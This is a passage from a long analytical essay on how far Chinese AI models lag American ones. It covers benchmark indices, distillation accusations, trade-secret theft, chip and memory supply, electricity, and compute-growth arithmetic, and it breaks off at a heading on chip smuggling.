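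Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes a similar measure. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily reported about 3% in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The gap is clearly narrowing, but its size is uncertain, since Stanford's figure was 2.7% in the spring of 2026 and Bloomberg's was several times as large.

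A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 3.2% behind Fable 5 in July, a lag of four or five months. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the order of the models and the lag in months would stay the same, but the gap would become 8.2%. Converting a 3% gap into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising on the same test. October's 3% also predates Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were both released in November.

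Composite rankings can mislead in a similar way, because they depend on which tests are included and how much weight each gets. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July. The blogger scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the company's index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's, but objected that the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's own list and beat Fable 5 on 12, but the list had no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which Epoch ran itself.

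The July results still led Chow (2026) to write, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Two months later, ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that Kimi K3 had dropped from third place to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A Chinese model tends to look closest on the day it comes out, when its American rivals are already weeks or months old. Averaging over many releases, as the half-life does, removes most of this effect.

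### What a score costs

Most rankings compare models' best performance and give little weight to how much computing each answer takes. In tests of long office-style tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 wrote about 120,000 tokens per task, nearly three times as many as its predecessor, and took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5. Some of Kimi K3's rise in the rankings therefore came from working longer, and a comparison with a time limit would show a wider gap.

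But record scores by American models have become expensive too. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, at an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Customers on a budget are often choosing between cheap models, and Chinese laboratories do better there. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model of similar ability and price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more across the tests.

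High scores also overstate how well models do at work. Epoch gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong found that the two newest models did not meet Epoch's standard for employees either (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Models can still improve a lot on tests like these, so such tests should be better than school mathematics at showing whether a Chinese model has caught up.

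### Models that laboratories keep back

All these measurements date a model from its public release, but the laboratory that made it has usually had it for some time by then. The true lag is therefore the measured lag plus the time American laboratories wait before releasing their models, minus the time Chinese laboratories wait.

Mythos Preview suggests roughly how large the correction is. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, but its employees had been using a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, well above Kimi K3's. If the February version was as good as the announced one, an American laboratory had passed Kimi K3's level nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro came out. That would raise the minimum lag from 4.4 to 4.7 months. This doesn't account for the time Moonshot had Kimi K3 in house before releasing it.

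The correction is larger for the level of Mythos Preview. The first public model to score that high was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April, so a gap measured from public releases starts two months late. Projecting the Chinese trend forward, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement, or around the end of 2026 if Moonshot or Z.ai kept up its own faster pace. These projected gaps are longer than Kimi K3's lag of four or five months because the Chinese trend on this index was rising more slowly than the American one.

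In July scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. Both were public by October. If the suspicion was right, the best public American models were unusually old when Kimi K3 was compared with them. scaling01 also thought that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add another month to the real lag. Altogether, unreleased models probably lengthen the lead by between a few days and two months, which is not enough to turn a lead of half a year into one of two years.

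### Compared with a two-year lead

A half-life of six and a half to seven months is less than a third of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. If the United States had been two years ahead in July 2026, the best Chinese model would have scored no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points, but Kimi K3 scored 157.

Even the top companies have not held such a lead over one another. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 ranked first on the index for about a year, and that o1 had the next-longest stay in first place, at a little over three months.

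Each month of lead arguably matters more than it did in 2024, because progress is faster. At the old rate of 6 points a year, a two-year lead would have been 12 points. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lead is about 8 points, which is still short of 12, but by less than seven months is short of two years. If progress keeps accelerating, a seven-month lead could eventually equal as many points as a two-year lead did at the old rate.

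Cybersecurity tests suggest that a lag of a few months can already matter. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as equal in this field to an American model only four months older, yet the strongest American models were far ahead of it. Kimi K3 did better a month later, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, still found a wide gap. The models were given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to between 28 and 29.

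Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The network had no defenders, so the results don't measure how well the models would do against a real company. But they support part of Aschenbrenner's premise, because the field moves so fast that a lead of a few months can be the difference between a model that usually succeeds and one that usually fails.

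## How followers catch up

The first laboratory to reach a result also pays for its failed attempts. Suppose it tests ten ideas at $5 million each and one works. It has spent $50 million, but a rival that knows which idea to use can repeat the result for about $5 million. Waiting also saves money. If Amodei was right that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, a company six months behind pays about half what the leader paid.

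China could therefore stay about half a year behind without matching American spending. Which measures would lengthen that lag depends on how Chinese laboratories catch up. Better security at OpenAI, for example, would not stop them from learning from published papers.

### Papers, open models and people

All large language models rely on *attention*, a mechanism that Google researchers published in 2017. It relates each piece of a text to all the others, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an analyst says that Chinese labs have found algorithms that make these calculations about ten times simpler. The labs developed this improvement themselves, starting from a published American idea.

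Open-weight models save a newcomer the cost of pre-training. American companies also benefit. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models. Open-weight models explain little about how China's best laboratories keep up, because by mid-2026 the strongest one, Kimi K3, was Chinese.

Researchers also carry know-how that papers leave out. Fortune (2026) reports that China trains 1.5 to 2 times as many AI-relevant PhDs as the United States, and that many researchers are returning home. Nobody seems to have measured how much this shortens the lag.

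Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but the preview showed that models could gain a lot by reasoning at length, and DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months. To be effective, secrecy has to start before a result is shown publicly. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gave the example of Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurements, which showed that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi's colleagues persuaded him not to publish them. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer.

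### How distillation works

In the original distillation technique, from 2015, a small model learned to match the probabilities a larger model gave to every possible output. The American researcher Nathan Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers now usually train a model on a stronger model's answers. The model learns less this way because an answer contains only the words the stronger model produced, not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives.

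In an early example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

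The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). This is valuable for work that software cannot check, such as a legal memo.

Reasoning is harder to copy than answers, as Sunny Cheung, who studied Chinese military papers on distillation, said in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. American companies often hide their models' full reasoning, so DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The resulting explanation is plausible but may differ from how the model actually reached the answer.

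Distillation can't replace pre-training either. Anthropic counted just over 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese laboratories. If each produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, so a few million good answers could make a big difference at that later stage. A laboratory using distillation still needs a strong pre-trained model, and chips to train and run it.

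### The accusations

In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models but did not publish its evidence. According to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distill its models. Anthropic published its figures the same month. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

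| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Copied reasoning and programming skills for its M2 model |
| Alibaba | Not in the February count | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve Qwen |
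| StepFun | Not in the February count | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4 at coding and agent tasks |
| Z.ai | Not in the February count | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that hide their customers' identities. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with ordinary traffic. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These details make the accusation credible, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and did not publish the records.

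The NSA, CISA and FBI went further and called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work. They published no estimate of how much it had improved any model, and some of their details are inconsistent. They dated DeepSeek's campaign for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of its targets includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. They may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list of Moonshot's targets includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. Fable 5 had been public for only about a month when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Fable 5's answers could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

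The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at ten cents each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost only $15,000. DeepSeek avoided the far larger cost of developing a model that could give those answers.

### How much distillation explains

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, and the foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless". An analysis from Fudan University described the American campaign as an extension of older complaints about stolen intellectual property and predicted that it would lead to controls on models and algorithms.

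Distillation is a standard technique, as its defenders say, and American laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation even while the administration was accusing Moonshot of copying Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself. But the fact that it is standard doesn't answer the complaints about fraudulent accounts, or about breaking terms of service that restrict the use of a model's answers to build competing models.

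An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason China was catching up. AsiaOne reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing favours the second view. The lag shrank most in 2024, and by September of that year a Qwen model had overtaken GPT-4o. The agencies dated the campaigns from "at least late 2024", when most of the catching up was over. The timing isn't conclusive, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the lag might have grown since then without distillation.

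The companies that distilled most were also not the most successful. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but it was never the first Chinese company to match an American record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and July 2026. Anthropic's count covers only its own models, and only until February. Lambert reached a similar conclusion on different grounds. According to a reader's summary on Interconnects, he argued that distillation had a real but mixed effect, that DeepSeek's use of it was negligible, and that restricting chips would matter more. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause of China's progress.

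### Whether the secrets leaked

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China by June 2026 unless they locked down. The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He was also starting an AI company in China, and told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

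In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) and sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding appealed. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

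The Ding case is weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast because Ding took the files before Aschenbrenner wrote, and Aschenbrenner cited the arrest as probably a small part of a larger problem. The files also concerned chips and data centres rather than new ways of training models. The case did show that one employee could copy confidential files for nearly a year.

No prosecution or disclosed breach appears to show that China obtained a frontier laboratory's key training methods between June 2024 and June 2026. But a company may not notice a theft or may not disclose it, and intelligence agencies rarely publish what they know. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's guess that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If he was right, it is hard to explain why Chinese models were still half a year behind, unless their developers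 lacked the chips to use the stolen work.

Among the secrets Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep from China were new methods based on reinforcement learning. Seven months later DeepSeek published a method for using reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, apparently without having stolen it. If Chinese researchers can work out such ideas themselves, locking down American laboratories will gain less time than he hoped.

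### The price of a longer lead

Aschenbrenner thought a 10% slowdown in research was acceptable for the sake of security. A laboratory would then lose a little over a month of progress each year, which is worthwhile if the measures set its Chinese rivals back by more than that. But protection against a determined government would take much stricter measures. He wanted constant monitoring of researchers, restrictions on their freedom to leave, and data centres with no outside connection, including those that run finished models. A company would find it hard to serve millions of customers from such a data centre.

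Laboratories can also withhold their best models, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected users. Rivals then have much less chance to distil them, but the company gives up sales that could pay for more chips. Another American company can undo the benefit by releasing a similar model. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu argued that ending distillation would set China back only temporarily. He thought independent laboratories would suffer most, because big technology companies have plenty of their own data.

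A third option is to keep selling the models but watch who uses them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts get. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that honest customers who were wrongly flagged would get worse answers without knowing it. There could be many such customers. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and its software catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of honest accounts. The company would then give worse answers to 95 distillers and 999 honest customers.

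### Whether the leader could pull away

Copying may stop working if AI takes over the research. Aschenbrenner expected automated research to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If American laboratories automate their research six months before Chinese ones and then work ten times as fast, they will make five years' worth of progress at the old pace in those six months. Once Chinese laboratories automate too and speed up tenfold, they will need six months to make the same progress. They will still be six months behind, but the difference in ability will be ten times as large as before.

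Aschenbrenner could therefore be right about the military value of a short lead even if the lead never gets longer in months. The lag would grow only if Chinese laboratories sped up less than American ones. If they became only five times as fast, they would need a year of automated research to match the Americans' first six months of it, and two years to match the Americans' first year. Since they also started six months later, the lag would grow from six months to a year and then to 18 months. This could easily happen if China had fewer chips to run its automated researchers on.

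Until the summer of 2026, the measurements showed no sign that the United States was pulling away. Fable 5.2's large jump in November may have been the start of a widening lead, but one model isn't enough evidence to tell. Some Chinese researchers doubt that China will take the lead. In January 2026 Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, according to Liu in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. China could still stay close behind the United States without overtaking it.

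Automation would also make theft far more damaging. Aschenbrenner's worst fear was that China would steal the weights of an automated researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own explosion, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish.

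## Computing power as the basis of a lead

China has far fewer chips than the United States. Published estimates imply that the United States has five to fifteen times as much AI compute as China, and much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts.

### Counting the chips

Because AI chips vary so much in speed, analysts usually convert them into *H100-equivalents* by dividing each chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Epoch AI's two methods for estimating who holds them uses customs records, since nearly every advanced AI chip passes through a packaging plant in Taiwan, and adds an estimate of China's own production. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, a Taiwanese journalist reported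 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was a little over half as powerful as the world average.

The other method traces chip sales to the buyers. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips. If they make up a third of China's total, as Epoch AI's median estimate suggests, the share rises to about 8%. Neither method counts American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries toward China's total.

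A higher figure comes from the bank MUFG, whose *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gave the United States 75% and China 15%, and credited Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warned that their own data on China covered only verified systems and were a lower bound, because China discloses little about its data centres.

Ten to one is therefore a fair approximation of the ratio between the two countries, but the ratio between their laboratories may differ. Epoch AI estimates that the top five developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Compute may be divided quite differently within China. CSIS put more weight on whether China could gather enough chips in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

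### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The American total also includes Google's chips. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year.

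These new chips will soon matter more than the existing stock. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so Nvidia's 2026 output alone would more than double it.

The forecast for Huawei looks about right so far. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of the year, up 86% from a year earlier, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon together shipped nearly 400,000 more, so counting only Huawei's chips understates China's output.

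SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is well behind TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes on older ones, which is slower and more error-prone. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

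There is no reliable public figure for SMIC's *yield*, the share of its chips that work. Epoch AI illustrated the problem by assuming a 70% yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If defects fall at random, the chance of a chip escaping them shrinks exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

A 70% yield at that size means about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size the machines can print, the yield would be only 12%. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, for which the formula gives a yield of 18%. The Ascend 950 contains two of about 400 square millimetres, for which it gives 35%. The true yields could be quite different, but the gap shows why Huawei would shrink its processor when it needed a faster one. Huawei also got many of the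 910C's processors from TSMC, through a front company, and now depends much more on SMIC.

Memory is an even tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the last of it to go into chips in 2026. Chinese factories can so far replace little of that foreign supply, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

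| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The slower memory is adequate for reading a user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It is much less suitable for writing the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly.

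If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the computing power it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much in total. Epoch AI expects new Chinese factories to cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's newer designs to raise its advantage per gigabyte to 9 times. Nvidia would then still produce about 100 times as much computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

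These forecasts rely on outside estimates of factory capacity and on Nvidia designs that could change. They also measure output by how much arithmetic the chips can do, which favors Nvidia. Measured by how fast the chips can move data, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's rather than 1%. Huawei also links far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though distant chips in the larger system have to share connections. These differences don't come near closing the gap. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also argued that Huawei could not catch Nvidia, as part of a case for keeping the export controls.

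### Whether 7 nanometres was enough

Aschenbrenner was right that China could make usable AI chips at 7 nanometres. Chinese developers use them to run and refine models, but training one from scratch has proved harder, partly because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they can't get Western ones.

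That extra cost has grown since 2024, when Huawei's chip provided 40% to 50% as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's, by Aschenbrenner's figures. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Huawei's chip provides about 30% as much. The two chips provide equal memory speed per dollar, so Huawei's is better value for running AI models than for training them.

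His larger mistake so far was thinking that China might soon have ample compute, though he was less sure of this. Huawei would have to make 46 million chips half as fast as an H100 to match Nvidia's output for 2026, about thirty times as many as it makes. If Epoch AI is right about memory, China's own factories will still not supply ample compute by 2028.

### Electricity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. He thought American electricity production would have to grow by tens of per cent by the end of the decade to power the data centres he foresaw.

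Cheap, plentiful power helps make up for inefficient chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* used Epoch AI's ownership database to put China's share of AI compute at about 11%, measured in gigawatts. In the same database, China's share of computing speed was just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two figures may not cover quite the same date or chips, but they suggest that Chinese-owned chips use about twice the average power for the same work.

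But extra power stations cannot make up for a shortage of memory. An American company that is short of power can also do more with what it has by buying newer chips. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation before it. China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if its chip factories caught up while American data centres were still waiting for power. Europe 2031 does not expect this soon, and assumes that China's share will reach only about 15% by 2031.

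### What a tenfold gap is worth

How far ahead ten times as much compute puts a country depends on how quickly better methods reduce the need for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, presented the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and used it to estimate this. They described a model's capability *C* as

C = k ln F + b

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences between them should reflect compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

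This estimate is very rough. The three families separately gave factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

Patel and Han (2026) found a slower rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or just under twofold a year. The models were tiny, and because the study tested only pre-training, it would have missed the large gains from reasoning.

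Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and both improve their methods sixfold a year. The table shows their effective compute, which counts better methods as extra chips.

| Time from now | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 12 months | 600 | 60 |
| 15.4 months | 1,000 | 100 |

The follower reaches the leader's present level after ln 10 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months. By then the leader has reached 1,000, so the tenfold gap remains. The follower would need 40 months if methods improved only twofold a year, and nine months if they improved twentyfold.

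In practice both sides also add chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, this makes effective compute grow thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is only about eight months behind. A fivefold gap in compute gives a lag of just under six months, and a fifteenfold gap nine and a half. The half-life of six and a half to seven months measured on Epoch AI's index falls within that range. A large gap in compute is therefore compatible with a small gap in models, even if Chinese laboratories are no more efficient than American ones.

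The close match is partly luck, because a laboratory's training runs need not be proportional to its country's chips, and the growth rates are uncertain. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) casts doubt on the fivefold figure in particular. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He concluded that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. His finding is more believable because Anthropic supports strict chip controls, and the finding does not obviously help its case for them.

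One of Kaplan's examples shows how much models can improve after pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these, though it also takes compute.

If training compute has grown more slowly than fivefold a year, a tenfold gap in compute should mean a lead of more than eight months, and up to 15 if compute has not grown at all. Chinese laboratories would then be closer to American ones than you would expect from China's share of chips. They might have better methods, or a larger share of their country's chips than American laboratories have of theirs.

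A training run of 10^26 operations is also within China's reach. If Ascend 950DT chips kept up a fifth of their top 8-bit speed, about what DeepSeek got from its H800s, around 58,000 of them could finish the run in 100 days. That is less than a fifth of the number Huawei will make in 2026. Getting the software to work is probably a bigger obstacle than finding the chips. Amodei's forecast that powerful AI would take millions of chips could still prove correct, because it concerned more capable systems and could include the compute for research as well as the final run.

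### Efficient followers or a delayed shortage

Some analysts think Chinese laboratories have simply learned to get more out of less computing power. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that a lack of compute had led them to develop a more efficient form of attention, while American laboratories at first relied on more chips. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, said Chinese models handled around 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. These efficiencies could keep the gap at about half a year for a long time, since a follower also avoids many of the leader's failed experiments. But American laboratories, which have ten times as many chips, can also use these methods once they are public.

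The other view is that a compute shortage does its damage later, by slowing research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering at a leading laboratory by a factor of 1.6 but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2, partly because research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If a shortage of experiments held China's methods to a fourfold improvement a year while American methods improved sixfold, a tenfold gap in effective compute would become fifteenfold after one year and more than twentyfold after two. Copying American methods would narrow the gap, so this argument is strongest if American laboratories keep them secret.

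Developers with more compute may also gain more from better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grew with model size. Ho and colleagues had to assume that progress was equally fast at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If the gains grow with scale, a follower with less compute gets less from copying a method than the leader got from it, and the arithmetic above is too favorable to China.

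The case for a delayed shortage is even stronger for AI agents, which use compute for as long as they work. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The capacity measure includes memory and the links between chips, the areas where China has trouble. A country with a model as good as its rival's but a tenth of the capacity could run only about a tenth as many copies.

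There are already signs in commercial use that Chinese AI firms are short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their low prices and free models must explain some of that gap, so it is weak evidence of a shortage. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, found that Western chips still produced most of the text that DeepSeek's models wrote for users.

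So far, the first view explains the models better, and the second explains their use better. The two views differ mainly about what will happen next, and several observations would help decide between them.

| Observation | If efficiency is enough | If the shortage shows later |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in models after the foreign memory runs out | Stays near half a year | Lengthens in 2027 and 2028 |
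| New methods from Chinese laboratories | Appear as often as before | Become rarer as experiments are harder to run |
| Long tasks with equal time and chips | Chinese models match American ones of similar ability | Chinese models need more of both |
| Service to customers | Grows quickly at low prices | Brings rationing, slower answers or higher prices |

The lag is the easiest of these to measure, but a change in it will be hard to interpret unless someone also tracks how much compute Chinese laboratories actually have, because legal imports, smuggling and rented chips could all replace what Huawei fails to make. It would also help to know how laboratories divide their compute between research and serving customers. Anthropic has begun to publish its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Similar figures from DeepSeek or Moonshot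 would show whether serving more users was leaving their researchers short of chips.

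## Smuggled chips and rented computing abroad

Apart from buying chips under licence, Chinese AI companies have two ways to use American chips that the export controls were meant to deny them. Smugglers can ship the chips into China through a third country, which breaks American law, so stopping them is mostly a matter of enforcement. Companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which they did for years because the rules generally allowed it until November 2026.

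### Three smuggling cases

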